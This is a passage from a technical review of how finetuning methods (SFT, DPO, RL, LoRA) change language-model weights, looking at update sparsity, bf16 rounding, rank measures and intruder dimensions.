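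They also report that the restricted run nearly reproduced the fully trained model, with 94.0% of the weights matching within 0.00001 for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. These figures overstate the agreement because the frozen weights match automatically. If the DPO run left about 81% of the weights unchanged, as in the released Tulu model, the 6% that differ are roughly a third of the weights the restricted run could train.

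All the weights matched within 0.0001, but this is a weak test because, at a learning rate of 0.0000005, a weight needs about 200 steps of typical size in one direction to move that far. Many of the starting model's weights might therefore match equally well. The accuracy results are more convincing, although they don't show that the choice of weights matters. Training 4,096 random weights also improved accuracy in the OLMo-1B experiment described earlier, so the natural comparison is with training a random set of the same size.

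Zhu and colleagues used their bf16-aware test to repeat the sparsity measurement on newer models. Across all their models, SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% of the weights unchanged, and RL left 36% to 92% unchanged.

| Model family | Unchanged under SFT | Unchanged under RL |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2.8% | 36.3% to 53.8% (five runs) |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B | 0.6% | 69.5% |
| UniReason-Qwen3-14B | 18.8% | 68.3% |

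The UniReason row is the closest to a controlled comparison, because both models started from the same base and reached similar mathematics scores. The lowest RL figures, 36.3% and 38.4%, come from unusually long training on mixed data. Mukherjee and colleagues saw a similar trend within one PRIME run, where sparsity fell during training and then levelled off at around 80%.

The training method alone does not determine sparsity, so nobody can reliably infer the method from a sparsity figure. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by SFT on answers the model generated itself, about 91% of the weights stayed the same. In Zephyr-7B-beta, a model trained with DPO on data unlike its own output, only 8% of the weights stayed the same. Wu and colleagues list an SFT model with 60% unchanged and an RL model with 47%, both by the fixed-tolerance test.

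Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the main cause of sparsity is training on text close to what the model would already write. They found that the KL penalty, a term that many RL methods add to keep the model's outputs near the starting model's, had little effect. A GRPO run with the penalty left 69.8% of the weights unchanged, and one without it left 68.8% unchanged. Many of their other comparisons rely on public checkpoints, so differences in learning rate and training length could account for part of the pattern.

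### Zero gradients, rounding or a bias

A weight can end at its starting value because its gradient was zero throughout, because its movement was too small to reach another bf16 value, or because it moved away and came back.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared 21 checkpoints from one PRIME run to find weights that changed and then returned to their starting values. At the end, about 20% of the weights differed from the base, 8% had changed and returned, and 72% had never changed. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would therefore miss more than a quarter of the weights that ever changed (8 of 28). Some of these may have barely moved, because when a master weight is close to the midpoint between two bf16 values, tiny steps can flip the stored value back and forth.

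They describe the 8% as weights whose gradients cancelled out and the 72% as untouched. But they inferred this from stored weights, where a zero gradient and an update lost to rounding look the same.

In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights with GRPO and measured their gradients. About 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet each step left about 99% of the bf16 values unchanged. Zero gradients therefore can't be the main reason most values stayed the same, at least in their runs.

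Their explanation starts with Adam, which divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If the gradient is steady, this ratio is about 1 and the step is about the size of the learning rate. A step usually changes the bf16 value only if it is larger than about 1/256 of the weight. At their learning rate of 0.000003, a single step is therefore likely to change only weights smaller than about 0.0008 (256 × 0.000003). Between 95% and 98% of the weights in the five models are larger than that. The measured sparsity is slightly higher, partly because Adam takes smaller steps when a gradient keeps changing sign.

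Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, show directly how the number format affects the count of changed weights. In their RL system, the training program regularly copies its weights to the machines that generate answers. For a GRPO run on a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model, they counted how many weights changed between consecutive copies, using several formats for the same training.

| Format | Weights changed between copies |
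|---|---|
| float32 | 99.46% |
| FP16 (16 bits, finer spacing than bf16) | 2.43% |
| bf16 | 0.61% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 0.07% |

The bf16 and float32 figures were nearly the same in four other RL set-ups. Only the format differs between the rows, so this is the clearest evidence that rounding produces most of the sparsity from one step to the next.

Over a whole run, small steps accumulate in the master copy, and many more weights change. Zhu and colleagues tested the role of rounding by raising the learning rate, and the apparent sparsity largely disappeared. This fits the rounding explanation, but a higher learning rate also moves the weights further, so the test doesn't isolate rounding. Storing the weights in float32 is a cleaner test. Zhu and colleagues cite a study by Shenfeld and colleagues in which sparsity mostly vanished in float32, without any improvement in task performance. Nearly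 every float32 weight also changed in Altaf's DPO runs, whereas 81% of the weights in the bf16 Tulu 3 8B model appear unchanged after DPO.

Altaf's measurements of OLMo 2 1B also fit. In the DPO diff, 39% of the entries were exactly zero, as were 52% in the RL diff. Both stages had a relative drift of less than half a percent, and neighbouring bf16 values are 0.39% to 0.78% apart, so a typical weight moved by about one spacing or less. In such cases, high sparsity is mostly a result of the small drift and not a separate finding.

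The learning rate probably also explains part of the difference between SFT and RL. Developers usually choose smaller learning rates for RL, and Miahi and Belilovsky found that their GRPO runs became unstable above about 0.000005. At 0.00002, the rate in the weight-decay example above, a single step could change weights with magnitudes up to about 0.005, more than six times the largest magnitude a step could change in their RL runs.

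Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding only partly explains why so many weights appear unchanged. Their training program accumulates small changes in float32, so a weight that is repeatedly pushed in the same direction should eventually reach a new bf16 value. They think RL consistently favors updating certain weights because of the geometry of the pretrained weights, and that rounding makes this bias look like sparsity.

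Whether a stored weight changes depends on its size and on how consistently the gradient pushes it in one direction, as well as on the learning rate and the number of steps. For example, suppose a weight near 0.02 receives 1,000 steps of 0.000001 each. If the steps all point the same way, the weight moves by 0.001, or about eight bf16 spacings. If their directions are random, it typically moves by about 0.00003, which is about half the distance it needs to round to the next bf16 value.

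This may also explain why training on the model's own output gives sparse diffs. When the model has little left to learn from the text, gradients may more often change direction between batches, which would shorten Adam's steps. Small gradients alone would not shorten them much, because Adam rescales small gradients.

### Shared positions, different directions

Zhu and colleagues base their claim of a bias partly on the overlap between runs. They recorded which weights had changed in the 13th layer of five models trained with RL from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, using different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they calculated the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of weights that changed in both runs divided by the number that changed in at least one. The average across pairs was between 0.55 and 0.60 for each of the layer's seven matrices, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 if the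 changed positions in each run were random.

If two runs each changed a random 60% of the weights, 36% would change in both and 84% in at least one, which gives an overlap of 0.43. An overlap of 0.58 means that 44% changed in both, so 73% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, moderately more than the 60% expected by chance.

Mukherjee and colleagues found overlaps further above chance in some comparisons. Two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed shared 60.5% of their changed positions, against 36.7% expected by chance. Of the positions that changed in a DPO model, 59.1% also changed in a PRIME model trained from the same starting point, against 23.0% expected by chance.

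The same positions also tend to change repeatedly within a run. Hu and colleagues found that by the tenth copy of the weights, 72% to 77% of the positions that had just changed had also changed before. If a random 0.6% of positions changed with each copy, that figure would be only about 5%.

All these chance levels assume that every position is equally likely to change, but rounding makes small weights much more likely to change than large ones. Runs from the same base start with the same small weights, so their changed positions would overlap even if training did not otherwise favour any positions. Zhu and colleagues found that RL changed small weights more often than chance. They also found that the changed positions form stripes along the rows of the query, key and value matrices and the columns of the output matrix. The stripes suggest a more organised pattern, but a baseline matched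 for weight size would show how much of the overlap remains after accounting for weight size.

Wu and colleagues, by contrast, seem to report no shared pattern. They compared the weight diffs of two RL models trained from the same base, layer by layer, at 1.5 and 7 billion weights, and found cosines close to zero nearly everywhere. They concluded that separate RL runs reach the same skill through different shortcuts, and used this to explain why averaging the weights of two RL models lowered accuracy in their tests.

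The two findings are compatible because overlap ignores the sign and size of each change. For example, the diffs (0.1, 0.1, 0, 0) and (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0) change the same positions, but their cosine is 0. One model, DeepScaleR, appears in both sets of experiments. The base model's weight sizes may largely determine which stored values can change, while the data and random seed determine which way they move. The low cosines do contradict the stronger idea that RL runs make the same change to a shared subnetwork. The changes may still be slightly similar, since a cosine near zero can exceed the chance level.

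### What to report with a sparsity figure

A sparsity figure is hard to interpret without the number of optimizer steps between the two checkpoints. In RL with bf16 weights, it is normal for 99% of the weights to be unchanged after one step, and possible for only 36% to be unchanged after several thousand. The learning rate also affects the figure, so a comparison between SFT and RL is only fair if the two runs have similar learning rates and numbers of steps.

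The report should also give the storage format of both checkpoints, the test for equality, and whether the optimizer kept a float32 master copy of the weights. If it did, small updates that don't appear in the released weights are still in the master copy, and anyone who has it can measure the change directly. Otherwise, those updates were lost during training. If only one checkpoint is in bf16, rounding can make weights differ even where training didn't change them, so a researcher should convert both checkpoints to the same format before counting.

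Finally, researchers should state which weights the figure includes. Wu and colleagues found few changes in the embedding matrices of RL models, and some of those weights may have had gradients of exactly zero. The embedding of a token that never appears in the training text receives no gradient, unless the model uses the same matrix to produce its output scores. Including a large embedding matrix can therefore raise the sparsity of the whole model, regardless of how many attention and feed-forward weights changed.

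## How many directions an update uses

The singular values of a weight diff ΔW show how many directions it uses, but a count of changed weights does not, since even a very sparse diff can have full rank. Researchers who study rank usually call the whole diff an "update", although the word also means a single optimizer step. They tend to interpret a diff with few directions as a small, targeted change and one with many directions as a diffuse change.

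Strict rank, the number of singular values above zero, is of little help because nearly every finetuning diff has full rank unless LoRA caps it. Even a trace of noise makes the smallest singular values slightly positive. Researchers therefore use softer measures, which can give very different values for the same matrix.

### Five measures on ten singular values

Suppose a 10 by 10 diff has the singular values 6, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Their squares add up to 62, which is the squared Frobenius norm of the diff, also called its energy. In the table, σ_i is the i-th singular value, p_i = σ_i²/Σσ_j² is its share of the energy, and q_i = σ_i/Σσ_j is its share of the sum of the singular values.

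| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | number of σ_i that are at least 0.01 σ_1 | 10 |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ q_i ln q_i) | 8.0 |
| 90%-energy rank | smallest k with p_1 + … + p_k ≥ 0.9 | 5 |
| Participation ratio | 1/Σ p_i² | 2.7 |
| Stable rank | ‖ΔW‖_F²/σ_1² = 1/p_1 | 1.7 |

If the ten singular values were equal, the 90%-energy rank would be 9 and the other four measures would be 10. If only one singular value were above zero, all five measures would be 1. The measures differ here because the strongest direction has 36 of the 62 units of energy and the other nine share the rest. Stable rank depends only on the strongest direction's share, so it is 62/36, or about 1.7. The first four directions hold 85% of the energy and the fifth brings the total to 92%, so the 90%-energy rank is 5. Effective rank uses the singular values without squaring them, which gives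 weak directions more influence. The five weakest directions have 8% of the energy but account for 25% of the sum of the singular values.

The threshold count also depends on an arbitrary cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 1% to 20% of the largest singular value reduces the count for this diff from 10 to 5.

Altaf points out that three of the measures are closely related. The formula R_α = (Σ p_i^α)^(1/(1−α)) gives the number of nonzero directions at α = 0 and the participation ratio at α = 2, and it approaches the stable rank as α goes to infinity. A larger α gives the strong directions more weight. For any matrix, R_α never increases with α, so a diff's stable rank can't exceed its participation ratio. Comparing the diff with a random matrix on the same measure is more informative than comparing the diff's stable rank with its participation ratio.

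### The noise baseline

The noise baseline is the value a measure takes on a random matrix of the same shape. If the entries of an m by n matrix are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the squared Frobenius norm is about mn and the largest singular value is about √m + √n. The stable rank is therefore about mn/(√m + √n)².

A random square matrix has a stable rank of about a quarter of the maximum. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, that is about 512, even though the matrix has no preferred direction, because its singular values range from almost zero to about 90. Without this baseline, someone might take 512 out of 2,048 as evidence that training had concentrated the change. The singular values of a long, narrow random matrix are more even, so its stable rank is closer to the maximum. For a random matrix the size of the gate matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B (4,864 by 896), the expected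 stable rank is 49% of the maximum.

Altaf measured this baseline by subtracting two random initialisations of the same model. The result matched the formula to within 0.01 for every matrix shape in Qwen2.5-0.5B. For released models, he drew one random matrix for each real matrix.

### A few strong directions and a long tail

Altaf computed all five measures for the Qwen2.5-0.5B runs from the drift comparison above: SFT on 10,000 instructions, training on Wikipedia text, on Python code and on shuffled Wikipedia text, and DPO with real preference pairs and with the half-swapped control. He also trained a second small base model, SmolLM2-360M, on everything except the preference pairs. Within each model, the four main runs without preference pairs used the same optimizer settings and nearly the same number of training tokens, with three passes over about 1.7 to 1.9 million tokens.

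The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B as fractions of the maximum rank, averaged over 168 attention and feed-forward matrices. The last column is the strongest direction's share of the energy.

| Matrix | Threshold count | Effective rank | 90%-energy rank | Participation ratio | Stable rank | Top direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT diff | 0.973 | 0.816 | 0.541 | 0.381 | 0.097 | 4.2% |
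| Wikipedia diff | 0.972 | 0.810 | 0.531 | 0.365 | 0.093 | 4.0% |
| Code diff | 0.975 | 0.817 | 0.543 | 0.374 | 0.094 | 3.8% |
| Shuffled-words diff | 0.941 | 0.745 | 0.440 | 0.202 | 0.042 | 9.0% |
| DPO diff | 0.966 | 0.810 | 0.536 | 0.295 | 0.053 | 5.8% |
| Swapped-DPO diff | 0.967 | 0.811 | 0.537 | 0.304 | 0.055 | 5.7% |
| Pretrained weights | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.590 | 0.537 | 0.178 | 2.2% |
| Noise | 0.996 | 0.928 | 0.716 | 0.754 | 0.436 | 0.6% |

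The SFT diff has 97% of full rank by the threshold count and noise has 99.6%, so finetuning looks almost random by this measure. The stable rank of the SFT diff is 0.097, while that of noise is 0.436, 4.5 times as high. The other measures show gaps between these two extremes, with the SFT diff 12% below noise by effective rank, 24% by 90%-energy rank and about 50% by participation ratio.

These results are compatible. The strongest direction of the SFT diff holds 4% of the diff's energy, about seven times the share that the strongest direction of a random matrix would hold. The diff is therefore concentrated relative to noise, but an approximation that kept only its top few directions would discard most of its energy.

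The averages also hide large differences between matrices. Under SFT, the query matrices have a stable rank of 0.032, or about 29 directions out of 896, compared with about 225 for noise. The value matrices are closer to noise, with a stable rank of 0.251 against 0.535.

SmolLM2-360M gives the same picture, with stronger concentration throughout.

| Matrix | Threshold count | Stable rank | Top direction |
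|---|---|---|---|
| SFT diff | 0.951 | 0.025 | 8.3% |
| Wikipedia diff | 0.948 | 0.020 | 9.6% |
| Code diff | 0.963 | 0.034 | 5.5% |
| Shuffled-words diff | 0.863 | 0.009 | 21.0% |
| Pretrained weights | 0.982 | 0.140 | 1.6% |
| Noise | 0.996 | 0.354 | 0.5% |

Using far fewer directions than noise is not unique to finetuning updates, though. The pretrained weights do too, and so did the false OLMo 2 diff described earlier, which came from subtracting two unrelated checkpoints. Altaf's diffs are also more concentrated than the pretrained weights on average, but not in every matrix. In Qwen's down matrices, the SFT diff and the pretrained weights are about equally concentrated.

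### Concentration is not a mark of alignment training

Some researchers argue that alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and human preferences, mostly teaches a style of answering. If so, it might leave a small, structured change in the weights. The low stable rank of the SFT diff is evidence for this view only if training on other data gives a different result, so the other runs are needed for comparison.

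The stable rank of an update doesn't identify the instruction-trained (SFT) model on either Qwen or SmolLM2. On Qwen, the stable ranks for SFT, Wikipedia and code are within 0.005 of each other, and the confidence intervals for all three differences include zero. Repeating each run with a new seed and a new sample of data changed its stable rank by at most 0.0014. On SmolLM2, the type of data has an effect much larger than the difference between seeds, but SFT falls between Wikipedia and code.

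These code runs took fewer optimizer steps than the SFT runs, but matching the number of steps moved their stable rank further from the SFT values. In the longer code runs, the stable rank was 0.114 instead of 0.094 on Qwen and 0.042 instead of 0.034 on SmolLM2. On Qwen, training longer on code changed the stable rank about five times as much as switching between instructions and Wikipedia did.

Shuffled words fit worst with the idea that concentration is a sign of targeted learning, because this text teaches little beyond word frequencies but produced the most concentrated diff in both models. Altaf tested whether the diff mainly pushes the model towards frequent words. He converted the top output direction of each down-matrix diff into changes in token scores, and correlated these with how often each token appeared in the training data. In the last third of the layers, the average correlation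 was 0.33 for shuffled words, but it was also 0.25 for SFT and 0.19 for code. Word frequency therefore doesn't explain why the shuffled-words diff stands out, and Altaf has no other explanation.

The swapped-label control tests preference training more directly. Both DPO runs used the same prompts and answers, but only the real run had a consistent preference to learn. Their stable ranks were 0.053 and 0.055, a difference slightly larger than the gap between two seeds of the real run but far smaller than the gap between either run and noise. The control shares the unswapped half of its pairs with the real run, so it removes the overall preference but not everything the runs have in common.

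Two diffs can have the same singular values but entirely different directions, so Altaf also compared the directions. For each matrix, he took the 16 strongest output directions from each diff (U_A and U_B) and computed ‖U_Aᵀ U_B‖_F²/16. The result is 1 if the two sets span the same 16-dimensional space and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

| Pair of diffs | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
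| SFT, two seeds | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Wikipedia, two seeds | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Code, two seeds | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| SFT and Wikipedia | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| SFT and code | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Wikipedia and shuffled words | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| DPO, two seeds | 0.28 | not run |
| DPO and swapped DPO | 0.27 | not run |
| SFT and random directions | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Runs on the same kind of data share more directions than runs on different data, especially in SmolLM2, so the directions contain some information about the data that stable rank misses. They contain almost no information about whether DPO learned a preference, because the real run overlaps with the swapped control nearly as much as with a repeat of itself using a different seed.

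This overlap ignores signs, so two diffs that push the same output directions in opposite ways would score 1. The real and swapped DPO models behave differently on held-out pairs, so their diffs must differ in some way that neither the singular values nor this overlap shows. Singular values alone are an especially poor guide to behaviour. Altaf found that a random diff with the same singular values as a real one can wreck a model.

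These controls are the best available evidence, but they come from a single-author preprint and from models with at most half a billion weights. Altaf repeated most runs only once, did not repeat the shuffled-words runs, and ran DPO only on Qwen. His confidence intervals describe variation between layers within a run, not between runs. The SFT loss covered only the answers, whereas the Wikipedia and code losses covered every token. A larger model with stronger preference training might show a difference that these runs could not.

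### Thirteen released pairs

Altaf also measured 13 pairs of released checkpoints with up to 8 billion weights. Seven pair a base model with its instruct version, three are the post-training stages of OLMo 2 1B, and three pair a code or mathematics specialist with its base. The threshold count was 91% to 99% of the maximum for all 13 pairs, while stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than for noise.

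Each matrix in the diffs typically had between 22 and 243 singular values above the largest one expected in a random matrix of the same shape and overall size. This suggests that a diff has many strong directions, though far fewer than its full rank. Removing the strongest direction from each diff hardly changed this result.

The specialists do not differ consistently from the instruct models. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B has a more concentrated diff than the instruct model of the same size, with a stable rank of 0.194 compared with 0.280. At 1.5 billion weights, the order is reversed, with the code and mathematics models at 0.191 and 0.200 and the instruct model at 0.051. The released Qwen2.5-0.5B instruct model's stable rank of 0.280 is also almost three times the value Altaf got from his own SFT of the same base, and he doesn't know why.

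The lowest values, 0.012 and 0.013, belong to the DPO and RL stages of OLMo 2. These diffs are so small that only 13% and 3% of their singular values exceed what bf16 rounding alone could produce. The low values are therefore weak evidence that preference training or RL concentrates its updates in especially few directions.

### Low rank and nearly full rank

Before these measurements, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) suggested in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* that finetuning needs few directions. They froze a model's pretrained weights, θ_0, and trained only a short list of d numbers, θ_d. A fixed random projection P turned the list into a change to all the weights, so the finetuned weights were θ = θ_0 + P(θ_d). They then looked for the smallest d that reached 90% of the performance of full finetuning. For RoBERTa-Large, which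 has 355 million weights, about 200 numbers were enough for a task that asks whether two sentences mean the same thing.

The 90% target is fairly lenient, since a model that scores 85% after full finetuning would need only 76.5% to meet it. More importantly, the experiment measured how many trainable numbers finetuning needs to reach that target, not the rank of the resulting diff. Training 200 numbers can produce a diff with a rank above 200, because each number scales a fixed random pattern across the weights, and even one such pattern can have full rank in every matrix.

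Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, took inspiration from this result and hypothesised that the weight change itself has a low "intrinsic rank". They tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, on writing database queries and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. LoRA with rank 1 on the query and value matrices scored 73.4% and 91.3% on the two tasks, and rank 64 scored 73.5% and 91.4%. The strongest directions of rank-8 and rank-64 runs also overlapped clearly, while the weaker ones did not, so the researchers suspected that the weaker directions were mostly noise accumulated in training.

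This shows that a low-rank diff can be enough, but not that training without a rank limit produces one. Hu, Shen and colleagues also did not expect a small rank to work for every task. They gave the example of a task in a language the model had not seen in pretraining.

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) later found that the diffs from full finetuning had high ranks. They trained Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code. The 90%-energy rank of the diffs was 10 to 100 times typical LoRA ranks, even at the earliest checkpoint they analysed, and it rose with more training. It was higher in feed-forward matrices than in attention matrices.

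The rank limit also hurt performance in that setting. On a programming test, LoRA with rank 256 peaked at 22.4%, while full finetuning reached 26.3%. When Biderman and colleagues trained on a much smaller dataset of programming questions and answers, rank 256 matched full finetuning at about 50%. They note that finding high-rank diffs does not rule out low-rank ones that work as well, and that they analysed singular values only for the first kind of training.

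Biderman and colleagues found that one 4,096 by 4,096 query matrix needed about 2,000 directions to hold 90% of the energy of its weights, and that the diff had a similar spectrum. A random square matrix of the same size needs about 2,090, or about 51% of its directions. On this measure, the query matrix is close to noise, but the measure could easily miss a few strong directions. They also compared the finetuned matrix with the pretrained one plus random noise and found similar spectra. However, a finetuned matrix consists mostly of its pretrained weights, so a structured diff can fail to show in its spectrum.

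Mukherjee and colleagues reported that RL and DPO diffs have 99.2% to 99.8% of maximum rank, which is compatible with concentration for the same reason. The figures don't show how small a singular value had to be to count as zero, and a random matrix would score about as high. Nearly full rank rules out a strictly low-rank diff, such as LoRA produces, but gives almost no information about how unevenly the energy is distributed.

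In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that, in RL, the top direction of each matrix's diff is enough to recover over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. They kept only that direction, scaled it up to the whole diff's norm, and added it to the base model. On a mathematics test, the rebuilt RL model matched the fully trained one. A model rebuilt from an SFT diff in the same way reached only 2.5% of the fully trained model's accuracy.

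The scaling complicates both results. In the RL diffs, the top direction had on average 19.3% of the norm, so the rebuilt model contained it at about five times its original strength. In the SFT diffs it had 7.7%, so the factor was about 13, and these diffs were also about a thousand times larger than the RL diffs. An accuracy of 2.5% is far below the base model's, so the enlarged direction probably damaged the model. The SFT test therefore cannot show whether the top direction, at its original strength, carried any of what the model learned.

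Cai and colleagues also write that approximate low-rank structure is completely absent in SFT, which seems too strong. The top direction of a random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 3% of the norm. Their SFT figure is 7.7%, more than twice that, though well below the RL figure. RL diffs may well be more concentrated than SFT diffs, but the difference is one of degree.

Tests without this kind of amplification would be more convincing. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a version of such a test on robot-control models. It splits the RL diffs in one group of modules into their top four directions and the remainder. On one benchmark of the model GR00T, the base scored 62.4, and the full change to those modules raised the score to 81.6. The top four directions alone gave 81.2, and the remainder gave 65.2. But on another benchmark, the base scored 75.6, the full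 change 84.8 and the remainder 81.2, so the weaker directions alone recovered more than half of the gain.

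## How an update lies relative to the main directions of the pretrained weights

The singular values of ΔW measure how concentrated a change is, but not whether it strengthens directions that were already strong in the base matrix, rotates them, or adds new ones. To find out, researchers decompose the base and finetuned matrices separately and compare the results. The singular vectors with the largest singular values in the base matrix are its main, or principal, directions, and the layer amplifies inputs along them the most.

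### Comparing the two decompositions

An SVD of the base matrix W₀ gives a set of singular vectors ordered by singular value, and so does an SVD of the finetuned matrix W₊. The cosines between every finetuned vector and every base vector are used to match the two sets. If training changed nothing, each finetuned vector has a cosine of 1 with one base vector and 0 with the others.

Spectral drift measures how far a matrix's singular values moved. Zhu and colleagues define it as ‖σ(W₊) − σ(W₀)‖ / ‖σ(W₀)‖, where σ(W) is the ordered list of singular values. It cannot exceed the matrix's relative drift.

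Principal angles measure how far training turned the strongest directions of a weight matrix. Individual vectors can mix or swap places when their singular values are close, so researchers compare the subspace spanned by the k strongest. If the columns of U₀ and U₊ are the k strongest output directions before and after training, the singular values of U₀ᵀU₊ are the cosines of the k principal angles. The same formula works for input directions.

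For example, the base matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values 3 and 1, and its strongest output direction is (1, 0). Rotating its outputs by 10° gives a matrix with rows (2.95, −0.17) and (0.52, 0.98). The singular values are still 3 and 1, but the strongest output direction is now (0.98, 0.17), so the principal angle for k = 1 is 10°. For k = 2 the angles are zero, because both pairs of directions span the whole plane. The table compares this rotation with two other changes to the same matrix.

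| Change | Relative drift | Spectral drift | Angle (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the 3 to 3.3 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 0° |
| Rotate the outputs by 10° | 17.4% | 0% | 10° |
| Replace the 3 with −3 | 190% | 0% | 0° |

Principal angles also depend on the gap between neighbouring singular values, so a very small change can produce a large angle when the gap is small. Wedin's theorem limits the sine of the largest angle to roughly the spectral norm of ΔW divided by the gap between the k-th singular value and the next. For example, if the base matrix has rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1), the gap is 0.01. Adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries is a relative drift of 1%, but it rotates the strongest direction by 32°.

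### Intruder dimensions

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) looked for "intruder dimensions", which are strong singular vectors of a finetuned matrix that resemble no singular vector of the base matrix. They took the ten strongest singular vectors of each finetuned matrix and computed the cosine similarity of each one with every base singular vector. They counted a vector as an intruder if its highest similarity was below a threshold, such as 0.5, and summed the counts over all of a model's matrices.

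An intruder is still a combination of base vectors, since these span the whole space, but in high dimensions it can have a low cosine with all of them. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector that mixes all the base directions equally has a cosine of only 0.016 with each. In two dimensions, every vector has a cosine of at least 0.71 with one of two perpendicular directions.

Shuttleworth and colleagues compared LoRA with full finetuning, which trains every weight directly. They finetuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on six classification tasks, and 7-billion-weight Llama models on instructions, code or mathematics. The fully finetuned models had almost no intruders among their ten strongest vectors, even with thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. LoRA produced intruders at ranks up to 16 in RoBERTa and up to at least 256 in Llama-2-7B. A rank-2,048 LoRA model trained on mathematics had none and resembled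 the fully finetuned models.

The one exception was code, where LoRA and full finetuning had similar numbers of intruders when the researchers examined more than the ten strongest vectors. They suggest that code is far enough from ordinary text to require larger changes.

The comparisons also vary the learning rate along with the rank. For RoBERTa, Shuttleworth and colleagues set LoRA's scaling constant α to twice the rank and kept α times the learning rate at 0.0024. The learning rate was therefore 0.0012 at rank 1 and about 0.00002 at rank 64, while full finetuning used 0.00001. In a separate sweep at rank 8, higher learning rates produced more intruders at similar task accuracy. When they fixed α at 8 instead of scaling it with rank, even high ranks had intruders. A low rank makes intruders more likely, but the counts do not isolate its effect.

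### Shrinking the intruders

Models with more intruders also forgot more, measured as higher loss on text like the pretraining data. The rank correlation was 0.97 in the RoBERTa sweep and 0.59 for Llama-2-7B. The number of intruders did not correlate significantly with task accuracy in either model.

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues rescaled the strongest intruder in each matrix. They replaced W₊ with W₊ + (λ − 1)σ_i u_i v_iᵀ, where σ_i is the intruder's singular value and u_i and v_i are its singular vectors. Setting λ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. The table gives some of the results, relative to the unmodified LoRA model.

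| Model and task | LoRA rank | λ | Forgetting | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.7 | −33.2% | 0.0% |
| RoBERTa, entailment | 1 | 0.5 | −13.7% | −2.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 256 | 0.3 | −33.3% | −0.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 16 | 0.3 | −46.5% | −15.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, code | 64 | 0.3 | −12.7% | −5.0% |

Mild shrinking of the intruders usually lowered accuracy only slightly, but strong shrinking sometimes lowered it a lot. As a control, they shrank a neighbouring base direction of similar strength, and forgetting rose. This is good evidence that the intruders contributed to forgetting, although the control was likely to do harm because it weakens something the model learned in pretraining. Shrinking the whole LoRA diff by the same amount would be a fairer comparison, because any partial return to the base weights might reduce forgetting.

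An intruder count is also a poor way to compare different methods. With the usual settings, LoRA forgot less than full finetuning, although only the LoRA models had intruders. LoRA forgot more than full finetuning when its learning rate was high, or when the researchers trained one model on six tasks in a row and each task added its own intruders.

### The strength at which an intruder appears

A weak update disappears among the base matrix's existing directions, while a strong enough one produces a new direction near the top. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, a recent preprint, derive a formula for the strength at which this happens. It assumes that the update's strongest direction is in a random position relative to the base directions. For a square matrix with n singular values σ_i, the critical strength is

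θ = 1/φ(z), where φ(z) = (1/n) Σ z/(z² − σ_i²)

and z is slightly larger than the largest singular value. Rectangular matrices need an extra term for their shape. An intruder should appear when the largest singular value of the LoRA diff exceeds θ.

If one base singular value is far larger than the rest, φ is close to 1/z and the update must be about as strong as the strongest base direction. If many singular values are close to the top, φ is larger and a weaker update is enough. For a square matrix of independent random numbers, the threshold is half the largest singular value. Shuttleworth and colleagues had suggested a simpler condition that always requires an update stronger than the largest singular value.

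Xie and Alanwar tested the formula on 18 LoRA finetunes of seven base models. They multiplied each trained diff by 25 factors, recorded the factor at which the first intruder appeared, and compared it with the formula's prediction in 9,840 scans of individual matrices. The table also gives two simpler predictors and a later variant of the formula.

| Predictor | Within a factor of two | Rank correlation |
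|---|---|---|
| Formula | 82% | 0.66 |
| Median measured threshold of each finetune | 83% | none |
| Largest base singular value | 71% | 0.72 |
| Formula, averaged over two definitions of the top | 98% | 0.83 |

The 82% seems less impressive given that a single constant reached 83%, although that constant requires measuring the thresholds first. The largest singular value also ranked the matrices slightly better than the original formula did. However, the formula did separate matrices with intruders from those without in the models as trained, with an average score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

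The last row averages two thresholds, one calculated from all singular values and one that leaves out isolated large ones. Xie and Alanwar chose this combination after seeing results on their own models, but its predictions were also within a factor of two for 99.7% of the thresholds in six LoRA finetunes that other people had trained. Real intruders usually appeared 1.2 to 1.5 times earlier than the original formula predicts, partly because trained updates are not randomly positioned.

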